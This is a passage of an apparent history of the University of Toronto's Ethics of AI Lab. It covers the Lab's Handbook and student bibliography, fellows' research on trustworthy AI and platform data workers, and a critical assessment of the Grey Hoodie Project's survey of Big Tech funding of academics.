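More recently, the philosopher Lazar has questioned whether sentience is the right test, arguing that developers will soon be able to build AI agents that are not sentient but still qualify as persons under one political conception of personhood. Philosophers could either revise that conception to exclude these agents or accept them as persons. Accepting them would mean rethinking egalitarian political philosophy, because it has so far been able to assume that the members of a society are fairly similar.

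### Slater on machine creativity

Slater's chapter, "Automating Origination", deals with the objection that computers cannot originate anything. Ada Lovelace raised it in the 1840s about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, writing that the machine could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing later recast the objection as the claim that a machine can never surprise us, which is easier to test and refute. Slater covers this history, along with BACON, a series of programs that searched data for scientific laws, and closes with human creators such as Leonardo da Vinci and Albert Einstein.

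Lawrence Technological University in Michigan hosted a lecture by Slater on the subject in October 2021. In *Creativity and AI*, Slater argued that research on creative software would benefit from a fuller appreciation of what is nonhuman about it, and described AI as a technology that "in many senses, invents itself". On this view, asking only how closely a program resembles a human artist is a mistake, because a program that finds a pattern no person would have looked for may be creative in its own way.

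Sylvie Delacroix objected in 2021 that surprising people is not enough to count as origination. According to the students' summary in C4eJournal's *Chapter 22. Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, Delacroix argues that genuine origination makes people question their understanding of themselves and the world, and that others who share a culture can interpret it. A broken calculator can surprise people without originating anything. Delacroix then reverses Turing's question by asking whether anyone could build a machine that humans can surprise.

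Slater would probably reply that this again makes human creativity the standard. This is a fairly good reply about the works themselves. If a program found a new law of physics, physicists would have to change their understanding of the world whether or not the program understood anything. The reply is less convincing about who deserves the credit, because being open to surprise seems to matter for knowing what one has made.

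*The Lovelace Effect* describes how the setting in which people encounter a machine can lead them to see it as creative. The high prices that Slater notes for AI art may therefore reflect how sellers present it, so they are weak evidence that the machine originated anything.

Some humanities scholars have since focused on a different problem. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025) is mainly concerned about companies whose researchers make sweeping claims about language, culture and values while avoiding ideas that would challenge their assumptions.

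### The Annotated Bibliography

Each chapter of the Handbook ends with about ten suggested readings. The Lab's students produced a much larger list, the Annotated Bibliography of Ethics of AI, which anyone could read for free. Zulak reports that graduate and undergraduate students in the Lab's course on the ethics of AI worked on it with research assistants and student affiliates. C4eJ lists 56 contributors and editors over three academic years, nearly as many people as wrote the Handbook. Amelia Eaton was lead editor for the first two years.

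The bibliography follows the Handbook chapter by chapter. Under each chapter title, the students listed sources alphabetically, with a few sentences on each. An asterisk marks some sources, probably those from the chapter author's own reading list.

Most of the notes are neutral summaries, but some contain a judgement. Under Slater's chapter, for example, the students included a 1988 paper in which Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi denied that programs able to find scientific laws show how human creativity works. They added that his arguments were still relevant to current systems, although these work very differently. Notes like this make the bibliography more useful than a plain reading list, especially to a newcomer.

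Zulak said in July 2020 that the bibliography had "more than 800" sources, and the Centre later put the number at "900+". By the last recorded update, in June 2022, the students had added a paper on DALL-E 2, an image generator OpenAI had released that April.

Both totals are rough. Some sources appear more than once. For example, a paper by Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk against robot rights is listed under two chapters, with a different summary each time. But the chapter on computer science has 36 entries, and 44 lists of that length would come to more than 1,500, so "900+" may be well below the real total.

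The bibliography was still online in February 2026, but it may not stay there, given the gaps in the revived journal's archive. The same companion site offered free drafts of four chapters, including Slater's and Goodman's, which helped readers without access to the published book.

### Was it the first of its kind?

Zulak, writing for the university, called the Handbook "a first of its kind globally". In the same article, Dubber made the narrower claim that the bibliography was, as far as he knew, the only one of its kind.

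The Handbook was not the first substantial collection on the ethics of AI. The students' bibliography includes *Machine Ethics* (2011), a collection edited by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson about making machines behave ethically, and *Robot Ethics* (2012), edited by Patrick Lin and others, which covers topics from military robots to liability, privacy and the moral status of robots. S. Matthew Liao's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which contains Schwitzgebel and Garza's chapter, came out in the same year as the Handbook and from the same publisher. The Handbook may still have been the first work of its size to cover so many disciplines and regions under the heading of AI ethics.

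Other writers cited draft chapters of the handbook before it was published. C4eJ records that Linda Nordling, writing in *Nature* in September 2019, cited the draft chapter on medicine by Alessandro Blasimme and Effy Vayena. Angela Daly and colleagues cited Chinmayi Arun's chapter on the Global South in a report the same year. These citations show that individual drafts were useful, but they don't show what readers thought of the whole book. A bookseller's page carries an unsigned prediction that the book will stay relevant even though writing on AI dates quickly, but a sales quotation is poor evidence of that.

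### What came later

The Handbook appeared more than two years before ChatGPT brought chatbots into mass use. It discusses earlier conversational programs, including DOCTOR, a 1960s imitation of a psychotherapist, but it could not cover what happens when hundreds of millions of people talk to such systems, or the AI agents that now carry out long tasks with little supervision. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk 2025) centres on how generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, lets people experience technology as if it were human. Klenk argues that generative AI can worsen or ease older problems such as bias and loss of privacy, and that its ability to imitate raises new ones.

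Handbooks published since 2024 also divide up the field differently. *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics* (2024) has 37 chapters by philosophers and extends beyond AI to online dating, trolling and fake news. It includes full chapters on value alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values) and existential risk. Karina Vold (a former Lab affiliate) and Daniel Harris wrote the chapter on existential risk. In the 2020 Handbook, Korinek covered that topic in about three pages of the chapter on economics.

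Gunkel later edited the *Handbook on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which is less than half as long as the Lab's and favours traditions the field often neglects, such as continental philosophy and indigenous cosmologies. *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* pairs essays that take opposite sides of a question, which makes it easier to see exactly where two authors disagree. Readers of the Oxford Handbook's freestanding chapters often have to work this out for themselves.

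## Student and fellow research, and the Grey Hoodie Project

The Lab had 18 junior members and 13 faculty affiliates. The Centre for Ethics lists seven student affiliates, ten graduate research fellows, two undergraduate fellows and two postdoctoral researchers, but three people (Jamie Duncan, Anne-Marie Fowler and Noam Kolt) were both affiliates and fellows. Five of the graduate fellows served in 2020–21 and five in 2021–22. The list may be incomplete, because it includes no fellows from before 2020, although the Centre already had three research fellowships in 2018.

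Mohamed Abdalla, Vinith Suriyakumar and one of the undergraduates were the only students in computer science. Three others came from the Faculty of Information, and the rest from fields such as law, religion, medicine and criminology. C4eJ lists a 2020 talk by Suriyakumar on making predictions from health data with a method that limits what a model can reveal about any one patient. Sharon Ferguson, an engineer, used surveys to find out why some students who choose machine learning later leave it, and why women and men differ in this.

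### What the fellowships offered

The postdoctoral fellowship is the best-documented position. The Centre for Ethics first advertised it for 2019–20 at $43,000, but its membership list shows nobody in the post that year. The Centre raised the salary to $48,000 for 2020–21, when the philosopher Juliette Ferry-Danini held the post, and kept it there for her successor, Ori Freiman, who works on science, technology and society. According to the Centre's *Postdoctoral Fellow in Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the fellow had to do research, help with the Lab's activities and teach a half-credit course within 12 months.

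No terms are on record for the graduate and undergraduate fellowships in AI, but the Centre for Ethics' general fellowships give a rough idea of the scale. The Centre paid doctoral fellows $2,000 and gave them office space in 2018–19, and it offered undergraduate fellows $1,000 in 2024–25. Visiting professors got an office and library access but no salary, according to *C4E Visiting Faculty Fellowship (Ethics of AI Lab)*. If the AI fellowships were similar, they gave students a community and an audience but could not have paid for much research.

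Some members also had support from elsewhere. The Schwartz Reisman Institute chose Kolt and Suzanne van Geuns as graduate fellows in 2020 and added Julian Posada and Vinyas Harish a year later. The fellowships were worth $7,500, according to the institute's *Call for Graduate Fellows 2021 2022*. It would therefore be wrong to credit the Lab with everything its members wrote, and the affiliations and acknowledgements they printed are a better guide.

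### Freiman on "trustworthy AI"

Freiman's work clearly belongs to the Lab. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’* (Freiman, 2022) lists the Ethics of AI Lab as the author's affiliation, and the Centre for Ethics (2022) listed a talk with nearly the same title in the programme for its June 2022 conference on trust.

The phrase "trustworthy AI" spread after an expert group advising the European Commission used it in draft guidelines in December 2018. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, later called the idea "conceptual nonsense" and described the story around it as industry marketing. Freiman examines the concept and leaves aside the charge against industry.

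Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. Someone who relies on a lift is annoyed when it stops, but someone who trusts a friend with a secret can feel betrayed if the friend reveals it. On this view, trust requires the other party to have goodwill, or at least to treat being counted on as a reason to act, and software can do neither. Joanna Bryson, who wrote the Handbook's opening chapter, adds that responsibility for every AI system can be traced to the people behind it, so nobody needs to trust the machine. Mark Ryan considers a weaker definition, in which trusting someone just means calculating how likely they are to perform, but argues that this is still reliance. Ryan wants the field to speak of "reliable AI" instead.

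Freiman shares the worry behind these arguments, which is that people who treat a machine as the thing to trust may also blame the machine, and the company that built it may escape scrutiny. But Freiman expects the phrase to survive because officials, investors and many researchers already use it, and thinks correcting them would waste effort. Freiman argues that scholars of trust should instead examine the power of the institutions that ask for trust, and treat public distrust as a sign that something is wrong.

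The prediction is plausible, but the danger is less certain. Bryson's example of the car industry suggests that regulators can hold a carmaker accountable however people describe its cars. Freiman gives no case in which calling a machine trustworthy changed who was held responsible for it. Some philosophers also dispute the basic distinction. Braun, Bleher and Hummel point out that people speak of trusting guide dogs, artificial limbs and institutions. The limb is the best counterexample because it plainly has no goodwill, though a defender could say that its wearer merely relies on it heavily.

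### Posada on data workers

Posada studies people who label images, transcribe text and check results for AI developers through online platforms. Posada's *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work* draws on 38 interviews from 2021, mostly with Venezuelans. Venezuela's currency had collapsed, and for many of them the platforms were the only reliable source of US dollars. One retired oil company employee had a monthly pension worth about one dollar, not enough to buy half a dozen eggs.

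The platforms treat these workers as independent contractors and offer them little protection. Posada found that relatives, neighbours and online groups helped them instead, for instance with getting water or finding better-paid tasks, and concludes that the platforms pass much of the cost and risk of the work on to families and communities. However, Posada recruited the workers through eleven online groups, which would have made people who worked entirely alone hard to find. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of how common online support is, though this is less of a problem for the evidence on families and neighbours.

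The Centre gets little credit for this research. The paper lists Posada's affiliations as the Faculty of Information and the Schwartz Reisman Institute. A related paper with Milagros Miceli, *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), names that institute, a German ministry and a Canadian development agency as funders. But Posada did give a talk, *The Coloniality Of Data Work For Machine Learning* (2022), in the Lab's own series, and has since developed the subject into a book, *Platform Extractivism* (2026).

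### The tobacco comparison

*The Grey Hoodie Project* examines whether technology companies' money could distort academic work on the ethics of AI. Mohamed Abdalla, then a doctoral student, wrote it with his brother Moustafa, a student at Harvard Medical School. Mohamed presented it at the Centre on 9 October 2020, and the Centre for Ethics (2020) printed an abstract stating that Big Tech "is actively distorting the academic landscape". Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) brought the abstract closer to the evidence by changing this to "can actively distort" and dropping a claim to have shown the effects "in a rigorous manner".

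The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit scientists who would cast doubt on the dangers of second-hand smoke. The brothers begin the story in 1952, when *Reader's Digest* reported the link between smoking and lung cancer. Two years later, the tobacco companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put people's health before every other consideration. They also set up a research council, which boasted in 1986 of having spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Lawsuits later exposed the companies' motives.

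Abdalla and Abdalla identify four purposes behind this spending and look for a parallel to each in the technology industry. One was to look socially responsible. The people who ran the council's grants, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous, yet jurors at a 1990 trial saw a list of all the universities the council had supported. Their parallel is the Partnership on AI, which Google, Facebook and others founded in 2016 to study good practice. Access Now, a human rights group, left after finding no sign that the partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes.

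The tobacco companies also wanted to influence universities' events and decisions. In Toronto, for example, Imperial Tobacco withheld its usual funding from a law faculty conference after students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. For technology, the brothers looked at ethics workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of these workshops had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for Big Tech. The parallel is weak because Imperial was punishing a university, whereas an organiser from Google may simply know the subject.

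The tobacco companies also aimed to steer scientists' research questions. They funded the basic science of cancer and work on the theory that keeping pet birds causes lung disease, but not research on the effects of smoking. The brothers compare this with leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone". Finally, the tobacco companies sought out sympathetic academics they could use. Eric Schmidt of Google did something quite similar when he cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it.

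### How the brothers counted

The paper's most original evidence is a survey of professors' finances. To decide which companies to include, the brothers asked researchers in Mohamed Abdalla's department which firms counted as Big Tech, he said in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020). After a vote in which the brothers took no part, they settled on 14: Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Huawei, Samsung, Uber, Alibaba, Element AI and OpenAI. They left out Oracle, Sony and Netflix, among others, and point out that a longer list could only have raised the number of professors with ties.

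The brothers then went through the websites and CVs of 267 tenured or tenure-track research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. "Direct funding" means that a professor had ever won a grant or award from one of the 14 companies. "Any financial tie" also includes funding from these companies for graduate or postdoctoral study and any past work for them, including internships and consulting. The ethics group consists of professors who published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. The brothers entered "unknown" when a professor's website had too little information.

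| Group | Direct funding: yes / no / unknown | Any financial tie: yes / no / unknown |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science professors | 77 / 72 / 118 | 125 / 23 / 119 |
| Professors working on AI | 48 / 35 / 52 | 75 / 10 / 50 |
| Professors with an AI ethics paper | 19 / 14 / 16 | 32 / 1 / 16 |

The published percentages exclude unknown cases. Direct funding had gone to 77 of 149 professors (52 percent), and to 19 of 33 in the ethics group (58 percent). For any financial tie, the figures are 125 of 148 (84 percent) and 32 of 33 (97 percent). At Toronto, seven of the ten members of the ethics group had some financial tie, including four with direct funding. The other three were unknown on both measures.

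The brothers also searched *Nature* and *Science* for opinion pieces published after 2015 on the social effects of AI. They found 17, and 10 of these had at least one author with a past or present tie to the companies.

### How far the figures go

Information was missing for 16 of the ethics professors, so the true share who had received direct funding could be anywhere from 39 percent, if none of the 16 had, to 71 percent, if all of them had. The brothers may be right that a majority had taken company money, but the data do not establish it. Their claim that most of these professors "are looking to Big Tech for money" goes too far, because a single award from many years ago was enough for a professor to be counted as funded.

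Ethics researchers do not stand out, either. Among professors working on AI in general, 48 of the 83 with known funding had received it directly, which is also 58 percent. The brothers included this group because they suspected that the companies' interest in AI as a whole might explain the result, and it seems to. For any financial tie there is a gap, 97 percent against 88 percent, but it depends on very few people. If three of the 32 ethics professors with ties had had none, the two rates would be the same. (In the paper's breakdown of AI professors by university, the Stanford and Berkeley rows repeat those for the ethics group, but the totals fit the rest of the data, so the error probably doesn't affect them.)

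The survey also defines "ethics professor" broadly, since one paper on fairness in five years was enough to qualify. It covers only computer science departments, so it provides no data on the philosophers and lawyers who made up much of the field and of the Lab.

A tie to a company does not prove influence. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding can affect research even without a plan, and they do not claim that the companies intended any influence. In their view, professors need grants and so tend to propose work that a company is likely to support, and people who spend years around a company may absorb its view of ethics. The brothers think this helps explain why so much research treats fairness as a mathematical problem. That may be so, but computer scientists might well have taken that approach without company money, since mathematics is what they know.

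The brothers did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, which would be the obvious test. Such a comparison would be hard because they found only one professor in the ethics group with no tie at all. It would be possible to compare the 19 with direct funding to the 14 without, but this could detect only a large difference.

### Objections, disclosures and proposals

The paper divided its readers. Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, reports that academics at one conference rejected it as "conspiratorial". A NeurIPS workshop accepted it in late 2020, and a conference on AI, ethics and society published the final version in May 2021.

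Some academics told the brothers that peer review already protects research from funders. They replied that medicine also had peer review and did not consider it a solution to tobacco money. Reviewers can find flaws in the papers they receive, but they cannot assess research that was never done because nobody would fund it. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that the computer scientist Rediet Abebe made a similar point at NeurIPS. She said that one person may manage to keep funding and research apart, but the field as a whole will shift if many people take money from the same source.

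The analogy itself is harder to defend. The brothers concede that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that the harm done by an algorithm is much less obvious than a death from smoking. They say early readers had been defensive, and that they chose tobacco partly because the "negative gut reaction" it provokes made readers engage more critically. That reaction may also have made some readers accept weak parallels too easily, an odd risk for a paper about bias. The tobacco history is more useful as a list of things to look for.

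Mohamed Abdalla's funding came mostly from the Canadian government, the University of Toronto, the Centre for Ethics and the Vector Institute, which gets about a third of its money from industry. He also interned at Google in 2017, which counts as a financial tie by the paper's broad measure. He disclosed all of this, and his case shows that such a tie indicates little about a person's views. Moustafa Abdalla reported no conflicts. The Centre has a strong claim to a share in this work because it was both a funder and an affiliation. Amelia Eaton, the lead editor of the Annotated Bibliography, edited the text.

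The brothers want every researcher to post complete funding information online, and every university to publish its position on whether companies may fund individual researchers. They also suggest separating the ethics of AI from computer science departments, so that companies could keep funding technical work while researchers who study its effects on society stay financially independent. Critical work often requires access to company systems, so they propose laws that would force companies to give unaffiliated academics that access.

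Disclosure is the easiest of these ideas to carry out and would have removed most of the unknowns from the survey. Separation would do less than it seems to without a rule about funding, because a company can fund a philosopher as easily as a programmer. Abdalla told Williams that a central body could manage industry funding for elite universities. This would break the link between one company and one researcher, though the body would still depend on the companies' willingness to pay. Abdalla was not optimistic, because he expected resistance from the many senior computer scientists with close ties to the industry.

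### Later studies

The survey describes four universities in 2020, and larger studies have since measured industry's role in AI research in other ways. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language processing. Nearly 28 percent had at least one author with an industry affiliation, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. They define such an affiliation as a conflict of interest whether or not it affects the author's judgement.

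Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences for *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counting a paper as industry-funded only if it acknowledged industry funding. The industry-funded share rose from less than 2 percent around 2015 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022, the last year of their data. Between 2018 and 2022, public and non-profit bodies funded about five times as many papers as industry did. But 12 percent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, against 4 percent of those with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. This may be because industry money bought better equipment and more attention, or because companies chose researchers who were already doing well.

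These percentages are much lower than the Grey Hoodie Project's mainly because they measure something narrower. In the 2021 survey, a professor who once had a Google fellowship permanently counts as having industry ties. In the newer data, the same professor appears only if a paper has an industry author or acknowledges industry funding. The lower figures therefore do not show that industry's role has shrunk. They also cover technical research in general, so they cannot replace the survey's figures on ethics.

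Neither study tests whether industry ties change what researchers conclude. Researchers in other fields have tested this, and Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of nutrition research in which studies fully funded by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies without industry money. That makes the brothers' suspicion reasonable, but a study of a drink or a food supplement usually has a result that could please or displease a sponsor, and much work on the ethics of AI does not. Bosten and Kleinberg also found that the main association for language processing research still did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest at its conferences. They propose adding a statement or a checkbox to the submission form, which would be a small step towards the disclosure the brothers had asked for.
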